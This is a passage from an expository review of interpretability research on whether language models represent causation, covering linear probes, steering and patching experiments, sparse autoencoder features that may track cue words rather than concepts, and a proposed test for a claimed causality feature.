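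The researchers trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using only questions that agree with common sense, and then tested it on the questions that don't. A probe that had only learned which real-world things cause which would do badly on the second set. They tested nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 in every model, while the models' own answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525, about as well as guessing.

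Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but fail to express it. They checked several other explanations:

- The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so a model could not score well or badly just by always giving the same answer.
- The probe still scored at least 0.919 at two layers chosen in advance, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best layer.
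- When the researchers passed activations from intermediate layers directly to the model's output step, the resulting answers scored only 0.500–0.583. The probe was therefore reading something that the output step could not yet use.
- Probes trained on random labels scored 0.64–0.69.

The last control is weaker than it looks because it assigned one random label to each pair of events, so a question and its reversed version shared a label. This tests whether a probe can memorise particular events, but a probe that could tell a question from its reversed version would gain nothing from that ability in the control.

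### What the probe might be reading

The probe isn't simply detecting the coming "yes" or "no", because its predictions nearly always match its labels, while the answers are wrong about half the time. But it may be detecting the order of events in the question rather than causation. The researchers trained it on 80 questions of the form "Does c cause e?" and the same 80 with the two events swapped. A probe could separate these by whether the question mentions the events in the same order as the story. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question. Even the smallest model scored 0.969, which is consistent with a simple cue like this.

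The two accuracies also can't be compared directly, because they come from different sets of prompts. Several models reached a probe score of 0.994, which is 159 out of 160, so the probe was tested on the 80 questions and their reversed versions. The models' answers were scored on the 80 questions alone.

Another problem is that Ding and Zhang describe the pairs in two different ways. In one place, the pairs differ in a word such as "cause" or "prevent", which reverses the sign of a causal claim. In another, cause and effect trade places, which reverses its direction. A probe that has learned direction could classify a story in which smoking prevents cancer perfectly without detecting that smoking is protective.

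The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between the arrows "c → e" and "e → c", and it picked the right one 98.8% of the time. But it answered "yes" to "Did c cause e?" only 26.3% of the time. The researchers counted "yes" as correct throughout these format tests, and they attribute the gap to the yes-or-no format. However, if some of the stories describe prevention, as their main example does, "no" would be a reasonable answer, and the model could give it and still choose the right arrow.

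The right arrow was also always option A. A preference for that letter can't be the whole explanation, because the model chose A only about 37.5% of the time when A stood for "Yes, c causes e" and B for "No". Still, shuffling the options would have made the test more convincing.

### Stories that separate causes from correlations

Ding and Zhang also wrote six families of stories to test whether the probe responds to causation or to related cues. In two families, one event directly causes the other. In the rest, the events merely occur together, share a common cause, or are described with causal words that the evidence contradicts. In two of the six families, the events occur together equally often, and the families differ only in what happens when someone intervenes.

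This is a much better test of causation, and the probe classified every family perfectly in Qwen2.5-14B. But the model also answered every question correctly, with "yes" to all 48 questions about direct causes and "no" to the other 96, so the probe's results no longer differed from the model's answers. The researchers read the activations at the end of the network, where the answer is nearly settled, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no". The first experiment rules out that explanation but doesn't isolate causation.

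The probe seems to detect something tied to the wording. When the researchers left both matched families out of its training, it correctly classified only 8.3% of the direct causes in one of them, although the model still answered every question correctly. They also wrote the CLadder questions in five ways, including a passive version and a Chinese translation. Probes trained and tested on the same version scored at least 0.95, but probes trained on one version averaged only 0.672 on the others. If the model represented causation along the same direction in all five versions, the probes should have transferred.

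The results were somewhat better on CounterBench, a benchmark of counterfactual questions (what would have happened if something had been different) about made-up things. A probe trained on CLadder scored 0.844 and 0.913 on CounterBench's two parts at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing the results.

### Removing, moving and replacing the signal

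A probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects, so Ding and Zhang intervened on Qwen2.5-7B in three ways. They first used only commonsense questions to find the direction along which the activations for a question and its reversed version differ most. They then removed this direction from the activations and measured how much the model's next-token predictions still differed between the two versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

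| Removed from the activations | Change in the difference between paired prompts |
|---|---|
| The fitted direction | −96.3% |
| A direction fitted to nonsense questions | −31.7% |
| A random direction | +0.7% |
| All linearly readable information about the label | −21.6% |

The experiment's design partly explains the striking first figure. The researchers fitted the direction to commonsense pairs and tested it on 30 commonsense pairs, but they don't report keeping the two sets separate. Removing the main difference between two activations makes them more alike, especially in the last layer, where this experiment took place and where the activation leads straight to the output. The random direction is too weak a control because it wasn't fitted to any pairs. A better control would be to fit the direction to half of the pairs and test it on the other half.

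The last row also casts doubt on a causal interpretation. Its method removes everything a linear probe could use to tell the two versions apart, yet most of the difference in predictions remained. The fitted direction therefore seems to contain a good deal of information besides the label.

In the next experiment, the researchers changed only the activation's coordinate along the fitted direction. This coordinate averaged 26.25 for commonsense questions and 24.09 for the others. Setting it to 26.25 on all 80 anti-commonsense questions raised accuracy from 0.500 to 0.512, a gain of one correct answer. Raising it to 33.83 lowered accuracy to 0.487.

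Accuracy is a poor measure of the coordinate's influence because the correct answer is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others. Pushing them all the same way would correct some answers and spoil others even if the coordinate controlled the answer completely. But the share of "yes" answers also barely changed, rising from 67.5% to 71.3% with the larger push. The coordinate evidently has little influence on the answer by itself, at least over this range.

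Finally, they took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at the last token with the activation from a correctly answered commonsense question that had the same causal structure.

| Replacement | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| The question's own activation | 0 of 42 |
| Original activation plus an average difference | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| Activation from a random other question | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
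| Activation from a matched commonsense question | 24 of 42 (57.1%) |

Ding and Zhang regard the last result as evidence that the matched activation carries the causal information needed to correct the answer. However, the activation was replaced in the last layer, and only the output step follows that layer. If the matched question's answer was "no", the model will now output "no" regardless of the story it was given. The replacement therefore corrects a wrong answer whenever the two questions have the same right answer, which would be about half the time by chance. The confidence interval for the 57.1% runs from 42.9% to 71.4%, which includes 50%. Replacing the activation in a middle layer would be more informative, because later layers would still have to combine it with the story.

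### "Because", "so" and "but"

Connectives are a more natural place to look for causal roles, since "because" introduces a cause and "so" introduces an effect. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) studied how GPT-2 medium uses them by having it choose between two completions of a text. The model should choose "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but".

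To find which connections between the model's components carry this difference, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference would shift towards the canteen visit if each connection's value in the "but" version were replaced with its value from the "so" version. They did the same for 13 relations, including Reason ("because") and Result ("so"). On average, about 200 connections recovered roughly 90% of the full model's preference, while 200 random ones recovered almost nothing.

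Many of the 200 connections found for a causal relation must serve the general task of using a connective to choose a continuation, rather than causation specifically. The 13 relations also include others such as contrast and time order, and any two of them had 80 to 120 of their 200 connections in common. A set of connections from an unrelated task, working out who receives a drink in a sentence about two people, recovered about 50% on average. The two causal relations were also among the harder ones for the model.

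Miao and Kan chose to study whole circuits rather than single neurons or features. Their data could still support a sharper test, because it includes prompts in which "so" replaces "because". This swap keeps the causal relation but reverses which event is the cause. If a unit's activity changed with the swap, and the unit also changed the model's choice between a cause and an effect, it would be a candidate for the third step of the ladder.

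### Causal parrots

Some researchers would expect the search for a unit that represents causation in general to fail. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that language models repeat causal facts from their training text without understanding causation. They start from a theorem that observations, however many, can't determine what causes what without causal assumptions.

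In their example, someone could measure altitude and temperature in many places and, with suitable assumptions, work out that altitude affects temperature. But an encyclopedia already states this conclusion, and a model can learn that sentence without seeing any measurements. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem, because the text supplies the causal knowledge that the measurements lack. They formalize it with a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. For instance, chocolate consumption correlates with Nobel prizes across countries, probably because wealth affects both. If a text explains this, a model can learn from it the right answer to what would happen if a country ate more chocolate.

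One conjecture is that language models answer causal questions correctly only because their training data contained the relevant facts and repeating them best reduced the training error. Such a model would also learn false causal claims, since it has no independent way to check them.

Researchers gave models chains such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of these questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, though the researchers warn that the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions in a smaller set about invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong", whose causal facts could not have appeared in any text. It may have learned the pattern of such chains from text, but applying that pattern to new things is more than reciting a fact.

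The parrot argument is mostly about where a model's causal knowledge comes from, not how the model represents it. Even to repeat that altitude lowers temperature, a model has to track which is the cause and which is the effect. It could do this with a general representation of causation that works for any two events, or by storing each fact separately. If the strict version of the argument were right, researchers might find units for many familiar causal facts but none that also worked for invented ones. Ding and Zhang's probe did work for made-up things at one layer, which is slight evidence against that prediction, though the doubts about what the probe was detecting still apply.

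### Causal structure learned from text

Pietsch argues that models can learn causal structure from text by themselves. When a model predicts the next word, the earlier words are the circumstances and the next word is the phenomenon to explain. During training, the model sees similar passages in a huge variety of contexts. Pietsch calls a word a "difference-maker" if its presence changes what follows and an "indifference-maker" if it can vary without consequence, and compares learning this distinction from varied contexts with the experimental method.

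On this account, models need neither the causal graphs nor the hypothetical outcomes that statisticians use to reason about causes. They can also apply what they have learned to word sequences that are not in their training data, so they do more than recite text. Pietsch adds that the structure they learn will match the world only if the training text is suitable.

Pietsch's argument depends mainly on that condition. Changing "the barometer rose" to "the barometer fell" affects whether the next sentence mentions a storm, so the barometer is a difference-maker in the text. Yet forcing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. A model could learn this from passages about people tampering with barometers, but it would then be relying on what someone has written about causes, much as Zečević and colleagues claim. Training also differs from an experiment because nobody sets the earlier words independently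 of everything else. Pietsch gives a plausible account of how models learn which words matter to other words, but that account doesn't by itself explain how they could learn about causes in the world.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) distinguishes "within-model causality", which concerns the parts of a network that affect its output, from "behind-data causality", which concerns the processes that produced the data. Word order can make the two hard to tell apart. If each token in a simulated text depends only on the one before it, attention to the previous token will match the true cause simply because of its position.

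The same caution applies to models trained on games. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues derived causal structures from the attention of a model trained on Othello and chess games in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024). On sequences of random legal moves, the model was more likely to continue with a legal move when its attention encoded a causal structure with high confidence. This result connects causal structure with good predictions, but the structure describes relations among the moves in a sequence rather than a unit that represents "causes".

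### Models trained on simulated causes

Simulations have the advantage that researchers know the true causes. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained models with 25.7 million parameters on simulated systems of interacting variables. In the test systems, a hidden factor made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X actually raised Y. The prompt contained four records, and the model had to predict Y for several values that an experimenter might set X to. The records came from passive observation, from experiments on X, or from both, with a separately trained model for each case:

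| Records in training and test prompts | Right direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half experiments | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

The last row has four reversals, about as many as noise in the records would produce even with a perfect method. In the middle row, the model had useful experimental evidence but often followed the misleading correlation anyway. It could use experiments to find a causal effect, but the observations often stopped it from doing so. When Xun deleted the observations from its prompts, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems without further training. Doubling the number of experiments while keeping the observations did not help.

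In a follow-up, *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), Xun tried to restore this ability by changing the model's activations. Xun ran the model on prompts with and without the observational evidence, then copied middle-layer activations at the observations' tokens from the run without the evidence into the run with it. On average, this had 89% of the effect of deleting the evidence from the prompt. The result shows where the misleading evidence takes effect, but it doesn't locate a unit for causation, because copying those activations amounts to deleting the observations inside the network.

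Adding a direction at the same place worked much less well. Xun measured the model's constant bias towards the wrong answer, which would be zero in an ideal model, and had set a target of 0.08 or less in advance. The bias fell from 0.382 to 0.311 with a half-strength direction and to 0.264 at full strength. Computing a new direction for each prompt was hardly better than using a fixed one. A single direction doesn't capture most of the observations' effect on this model.

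A probe could tell different kinds of simulated system apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.962 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CLadder questions, it scored between 0.022 and 0.292, so it ranked them mostly backwards.

Mohammadpour and Franke found the clearest example of a direction that carries information about a cause, in transformers with only 4,051 parameters. Each simulated system had one cause and two effects, each either plus or minus. Each effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the system. The model received the three values in random order, so position did not indicate which was the cause.

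If the probability is 0.8 and the model has seen one positive effect, the odds that the cause is positive are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A second positive effect multiplies the odds by 4 again, and a negative one divides them by 4:

| Effects seen | Odds that the cause is positive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two positive | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One positive, one negative | 1 to 1 | 50% |

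The researchers found a direction in the residual stream that represents whether the evidence suggests a positive or negative cause. The attention layer roughly averages the vectors of the tokens so far, so two positive effects produce the same value along this direction as one, while a positive and a negative effect cancel out. The model's final step, which rescales vectors to a standard size, then makes the value larger for two positive effects than for one. This happens because averaging two effects shrinks the part of the vector that identifies which variables have appeared, so the whole vector is shorter and rescaling enlarges the remaining parts more.

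For one system, the model inferred the cause from both effects even though it had never been trained to, but it gave too little weight to a second matching effect. The direction was shared between systems with no tokens in common, so it wasn't tied to particular symbols.

They then added multiples of this direction after the model had seen one effect. This changed the model's predictions for both the cause and the other effect in nearly the right proportion. For example, if the cause is positive with probability 0.8, the other effect should be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This result is stronger than most steering results because one change has to shift two different predictions in a way that follows probability theory.

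Even so, the direction represents the value of a particular variable, without representing that the variable is a cause. The model would have seen exactly the same data if the first effect had instead caused this variable, which then caused the second effect, with the same probabilities of matching. Mohammadpour and Franke therefore say that the variable's precise causal role can't be recovered in their setup, and nothing in the network could distinguish a common cause from a link in a chain.

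## Whether a feature follows the concept or the words that go with it

A feature that fires on "because", "therefore" and "thus" might represent causation, or it might only detect the words. The two usually occur together, so researchers can't tell which by reading the feature's strongest examples. They need texts that contain one without the other.

The most thorough tests of this kind concern reasoning. Some language models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and several groups have reported features for parts of this process, such as doubting a result or going back to try another method. But chains of thought are also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let's", so these features could be responding to the words instead of the reasoning.

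### Putting the words into ordinary text

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by George Ma and colleagues, tests features that earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning features. The researchers selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between written-out reasoning and general text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly, then inserted three of these words, or one or two short phrases, into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. Across 22 configurations, which varied the model, the layer, the reasoning texts and the way of ranking features, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

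That range includes weak effects. The researchers divided the rise in average activation by the spread of the activations, and counted any statistically significant result of at least 0.2. If activations follow a bell curve, a result of 0.2 means that a passage with the inserted words activates the feature more than one without them only 56% of the time. At 0.8, the threshold for a strong effect, this rises to 71%. The researchers also tried eight ways of inserting the words and used whichever worked best for each feature. Averaged over the 14 main configurations, 44% of the features reacted strongly and 26% showed no clear reaction.

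Inserting words isn't a perfect test either. A "therefore" in the middle of a recipe might make the model predict that an argument will follow, and a real reasoning feature would then also become more active.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not reacted to the inserted words. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern the feature detects and wrote two kinds of text to refute the claim that it detects reasoning. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as evidence against the claim if it drove the feature above half of its maximum activation. The second kind paraphrased the feature's own examples, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording, and counted as evidence if the activation stayed below 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini reported high confidence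 for 236 of them.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on plans for answering a question, but also on advice that tourists "first need to traverse the dense jungle path" to reach a temple. It seemed to detect a phrase such as "To reach the ruins" followed by words like "first" and "must". Another feature was active when a problem was split into parts, but also on "I need to wrap the plates separately". Wrapping plates one at a time is arguably a plan too, so this counterexample isn't decisive. Better evidence is that the feature did not fire on a paraphrase that still worked out a length of time in two parts, but without words like "first" and "then".

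This standard is severe, because a persistent search could probably find a few misses and false alarms for almost any feature, including one for a landmark. Running the same search on features of that kind would show how informative the result of zero is. The researchers also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison, so reasoning could still be spread over many features.

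### Why sparsity might favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might learn the cue word but not the reasoning. Suppose every activation during reasoning contains the direction for a cue such as "wait", with length 1, plus content of about the same length that differs each time. The content is spread evenly over many perpendicular directions. The SAE has a feature for each direction, and its training loss includes a sparsity penalty of 0.4 times the sum of the features' activations.

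The cheapest solution shrinks every coordinate by 0.2 and drops those smaller than that. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and so keeps 64% of its squared length. What happens to the content depends on how thinly it is spread:

| Directions that share the content | Typical size of each coordinate | Squared length of the content that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

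With 100 directions, nearly everything except the cue disappears, even though the dictionary contains all the right directions.

However, the calculation assumes that different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If the network had one direction for backtracking that was active whatever the wording, an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". Whether such directions exist is the point in dispute. A single direction for negation does work across many predicates and several languages, so the argument is weaker for negation.

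### Steering that raises test scores

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason at length. They ranked SAE features by how active they were near ten words that signal doubt, reflection or exploration, checked the top 200 by hand, and kept 46. They then steered the model with individual features while it solved problems.

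The paper's summary reports a 2.2% gain on benchmarks and 20.5% longer reasoning. Both figures come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but from different features. AIME 2024 is a harder set of 30 competition problems. Lengths are in thousands of tokens:

| Strengthened feature | MATH-500 score | MATH-500 length | AIME score | AIME length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3.9 | 53.3% | 12.4 |
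| 4395 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 56.7% | 14.7 |
| 16778 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 56.7% | 14.1 |
| 61104 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 66.7% | 12.0 |

The gain of 2.2 percentage points is 11 problems out of 500, and it is likely somewhat inflated. The researchers chose nine of the ten features in this experiment because they had raised the MATH-500 score in an earlier run. Only those nine of the 46 features had raised it by at least half a point. The AIME results don't have this selection bias, but the largest gain there is only four problems.

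Ma and colleagues steered with three features in Gemma 3 12B and found no improvement. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the worst result suggests that steering damaged the model's output in general.

The two steering results are compatible, since the studies used different models and chose features differently. However, Ma and colleagues also tested the SAE that Galichin's group had trained. Inserted words affected 59–77% of the candidates, depending on which reasoning texts were used, and none of the 40 remaining candidates they examined passed the second test. But they chose these candidates with their own ranking, which may have picked few of the 46.

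The disagreement is about what an improved score means. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often could raise the model's score, because the model would then go back and check its work. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier research raised scores on such benchmarks with simple changes to the wording. A direct test would compare strengthening the feature with inserting the words it promotes into the model's reasoning. If both helped equally, there would be no need to suppose that the feature represents anything more than those words. Feature 61104 is the hardest to explain this way, because it raised the scores while making the reasoning shorter.

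Longer reasoning is even weaker evidence. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing an important reasoning feature made a model write more phrases like "Wait" and "Let me think" without making progress. Weakening a reasoning feature can therefore lengthen the text, as strengthening one can.

As further evidence, Galichin and colleagues report that none of the 46 features appeared in an SAE trained on the model's predecessor, which had no training in long reasoning. Between 51% and 60% appeared after the researchers trained the SAE further on both the reasoning model and reasoning texts. So the features probably come from reasoning training. But a model that learns to write "wait" before checking its work might also acquire a new feature for that use of the word.

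### Backtracking without "wait"

Features may follow words rather than concepts because the usual kind of SAE has to reconstruct the activation at every token. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained SAEs on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Their example of backtracking without a usual cue such as "wait" is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the cue but no backtracking. After they removed the cues from reasoning texts, one of the new SAEs detected 66% of the backtracking, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

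Averaging probably helps because a word that occurs once in 100 tokens contributes only a hundredth of the average, while a property of the whole passage contributes throughout. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also found that token-level features predicted most properties of a reasoning step about as poorly as simple statistics.

This suggests that the network contains information about backtracking that isn't tied to particular words, and that token-level SAEs miss it. But the method suits negation and causation less well, because averaging blurs which clause is negated and which event is the cause. Such features could mark a context well, which is the second step of the ladder, but still be of little use for the third step.

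### Plausible features in random networks

Researchers usually label features automatically and then check the labels. To do this, they give a language model a feature's label and a passage with some words highlighted, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to compare SAEs trained on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model. The gap was larger for small models.

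A random network can't have learned anything about causation, but it still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore find features for individual words, and these features are easy to label. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

The networks did differ on one measure, the range of tokens a feature responded to. Features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, while features in the random copies responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature can therefore have a high label score even if it only detects a word, which is the first step of the ladder. A feature that responded to "led to", "because" and a counterfactual with no causal word in it would be harder to explain without training.

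The idea of testing a method on something that can't have the property being measured comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues did a similar test on a randomised BERT model, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

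Some of these correlations are flukes from testing many features at once. If someone compared 65,536 features on causal and non-causal texts using the usual 5% threshold, about 3,300 would pass by luck. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but it wouldn't remove a feature for "because", which really is more active in causal texts. A random network provides a baseline for such features. Méloux and colleagues suggest other baselines, such as randomising only one block of the network or using a partly trained version.

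### Features that miss rewordings

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features fire on new texts that resemble their own examples. They gave a language model 15 examples for each feature, had it write ten more, and counted how many activated the feature. Among 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with good labels, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. People compared the texts that did not activate a feature with its real examples and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

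So about 6% of well-labelled features were unreliable in this way. The real figure could be higher, since the researchers excluded features that were too rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These excluded features made up 79% of the sample from the million-feature dictionary they studied. Wider dictionaries also had lower sensitivity on average.

A feature can score well on this test without following the concept, though. In the paper's example, the feature's examples and the new texts all mention watermelons, so a feature for the word "watermelon" would get a perfect score. Paraphrases that avoid the word would be a much harder test.

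A feature can also fail on a paraphrase for reasons unrelated to meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2. These SAEs keep only the k most active features on each input. The researchers varied k and measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features, this rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary width made little difference.

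Keeping more features makes them less reliable because, with a larger k, the features near the cutoff have very similar scores, so a slight change can reorder them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Training the SAE to keep a text's active features ranked above their nearest competitors when the text is paraphrased raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

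A feature for causation that stops activating when "because" is removed may therefore be a word detector, or its score may have fallen just below the cutoff. Its score before the cutoff is applied can help distinguish the two. If that score drops to the level seen on unrelated text, the feature was probably following the word.

### Features that match a concept but change nothing

Natural text makes it hard to say what the right features would be. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained on artificial languages whose rules the researchers wrote. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so "+ 3" needs one more number and "+ 3 4" is complete. To write valid expressions, a model must track how many terms are still missing.

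The researchers found a feature that was active exactly when one term was missing. If the model used this feature to determine when to stop, setting it to its maximum should make the model add one more term and finish. But when they set it to its maximum, zero or a large negative value, the model still added the correct number of terms in every example they show. Changing a feature for adjectives in a small fragment of English also had almost no effect. The network may keep copies of this information elsewhere, or it may not use the information in the form the SAE found.

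Menon and colleagues then added a requirement to the SAE's training that blending the features of two tokens should blend the model's predictions for them in the same proportion. This produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did affect the output. Strengthening the adjective feature, for example, made nouns more likely to follow. But once the effect became large, many of the sentences became ungrammatical.

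The new training found no such features for nouns, conjunctions or the count of missing terms. The researchers suggest that the training favours features with a fixed effect on the next word. In their grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, but what can follow a noun depends on the noun's place in the sentence. If they are right, the training would also tend to miss operators such as "not", whose effect depends on what they apply to.

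Larger models show a similar gap. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six Pythia models at eight points in their training. By step 1,000, the first point tested, the probes could read the answer to a task almost perfectly in every model. Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with adding random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the probe's direction did neither better nor worse than random ones. In four it made the answers worse, and in one it improved them.

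Xun describes this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal. The experiment shows the first stage but not the second, because the direction had no clear effect in any of the fully trained models. The models' own answers did improve, and in the largest model they went from barely better than chance to 0.909, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That model must therefore have come to use the information, but not along the direction that the probe reads. Similarly, steering along a probe's direction for causation could fail even in a network that represents causes.

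### Describing what a feature does

One response to these problems is to study features without relying on the texts that activate them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only weights to work out which tokens a feature responds to and which it promotes. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens. To check such predictions, the researchers removed features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, pairing features that promoted a coherent group with comparable features that did not. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature with a coherent group changed the score of its main token more than removing the other feature did.

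This method gives good evidence about a feature's effects, but it mostly finds features for words. A group counts as coherent only if its tokens are also spelled alike, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". A feature that promoted "because", "since" and "thus" would probably fail this test. Liu and Deng also measure how a feature changes what the next attention layer attends to, which seems more promising for finding operators. The "opposite" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku work partly in this way, by directing attention to an adjective.

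Another response is to test both what activates a feature and how the feature changes the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on inputs often miss a feature's effect on the output, and that combining input and output evidence gave the best results on both input and output tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a random feature as a control. A language model is given text generated with the target feature strengthened and text generated with the random feature strengthened, and has to pick the text that fits the target feature's description.

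Finding that a label is wrong can also lead to a better one. The search for counterexamples led researchers to relabel a supposed reasoning feature as a feature for "To" plus a verb, followed by "first" and "must". The new label gives a more precise prediction of when the feature will activate, which further counterexamples can test.

### A test for a claimed causality feature

Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "cause and effect". It might be active on causal words, on passages about causes, or on whichever event is the cause. Debt and stress are good events to test this with, because either can cause the other.

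In most language models, a token's activation depends only on the text before it. The word "debt" therefore has the same activation in "The debt caused the stress" as in "The debt resulted from the stress", since the verb comes later. To test for roles, the researcher can add a second sentence that begins "The debt" and read the feature on its last word. The first sentence takes four forms:

| First sentence | Activation on the second "debt" if the feature marks the cause |
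|---|---|
| The debt caused the stress | high |
| The stress caused the debt | low |
| The debt resulted from the stress | low |
| The stress resulted from the debt | high |

A feature for the event named first would be high in the first and third rows, and one that responds to the verb "caused" would be high in the first and second. If a feature were on or off at random, independently in each row, it would show the right pattern for one pair of events at most 1 time in 16. Among 65,536 features, about 4,096 could match by chance on one pair, but only about one would match on all of four pairs. Using twenty pairs would practically rule out this kind of chance match. The researcher should choose the feature using some events and wordings and test it on others.

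The full set of tests gives each explanation a chance to fail:

| Test | Detects causal words | Marks causal passages | Marks the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation without causal words: "Had there been no debt, there would have been no stress" | Silent | Active | Active on a later "debt" |
| Causal words without causation: "They gave money to a good cause" | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Reversed roles, as above | Silent on the second "debt" | Equally active in all four cases | High only when the debt is the cause |
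| Ablation | Fewer causal words, but the same answers | More mistakes about whether two events are causally linked | More mistakes about which event is the cause |
| Steering | More causal words | "The debt came before the stress" becomes a causal claim | The model names the other event as the cause |
| Same search in a random network | Finds an equally good feature | Finds features that fail without causal words | Finds no feature that passes with new events |

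For the ablation test, the researcher also needs questions that don't involve causes, such as which event the text mentions first. If those answers get worse too, removing the feature has done general damage. If no answers change, the researcher should try removing similar features together. For the steering test, the researcher would weaken the feature on a later mention of the debt, strengthen it on a later mention of the stress, and then ask which was the cause. Steering with a random direction of the same length should not reverse the answer. The random network is useful only for the first three tests, because its output is meaningless.

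In practice, a feature may well give mixed results. If it passes the role test but steering has no effect, the role can be read from the feature, but the model may not use it there. If the feature does not activate when there are no causal words, its score before the cutoff will show whether it came close to activating. If no single feature passes the role test, the researcher can use the same sentences to look for a group of directions, as Doan and colleagues did for the polarity of statements.
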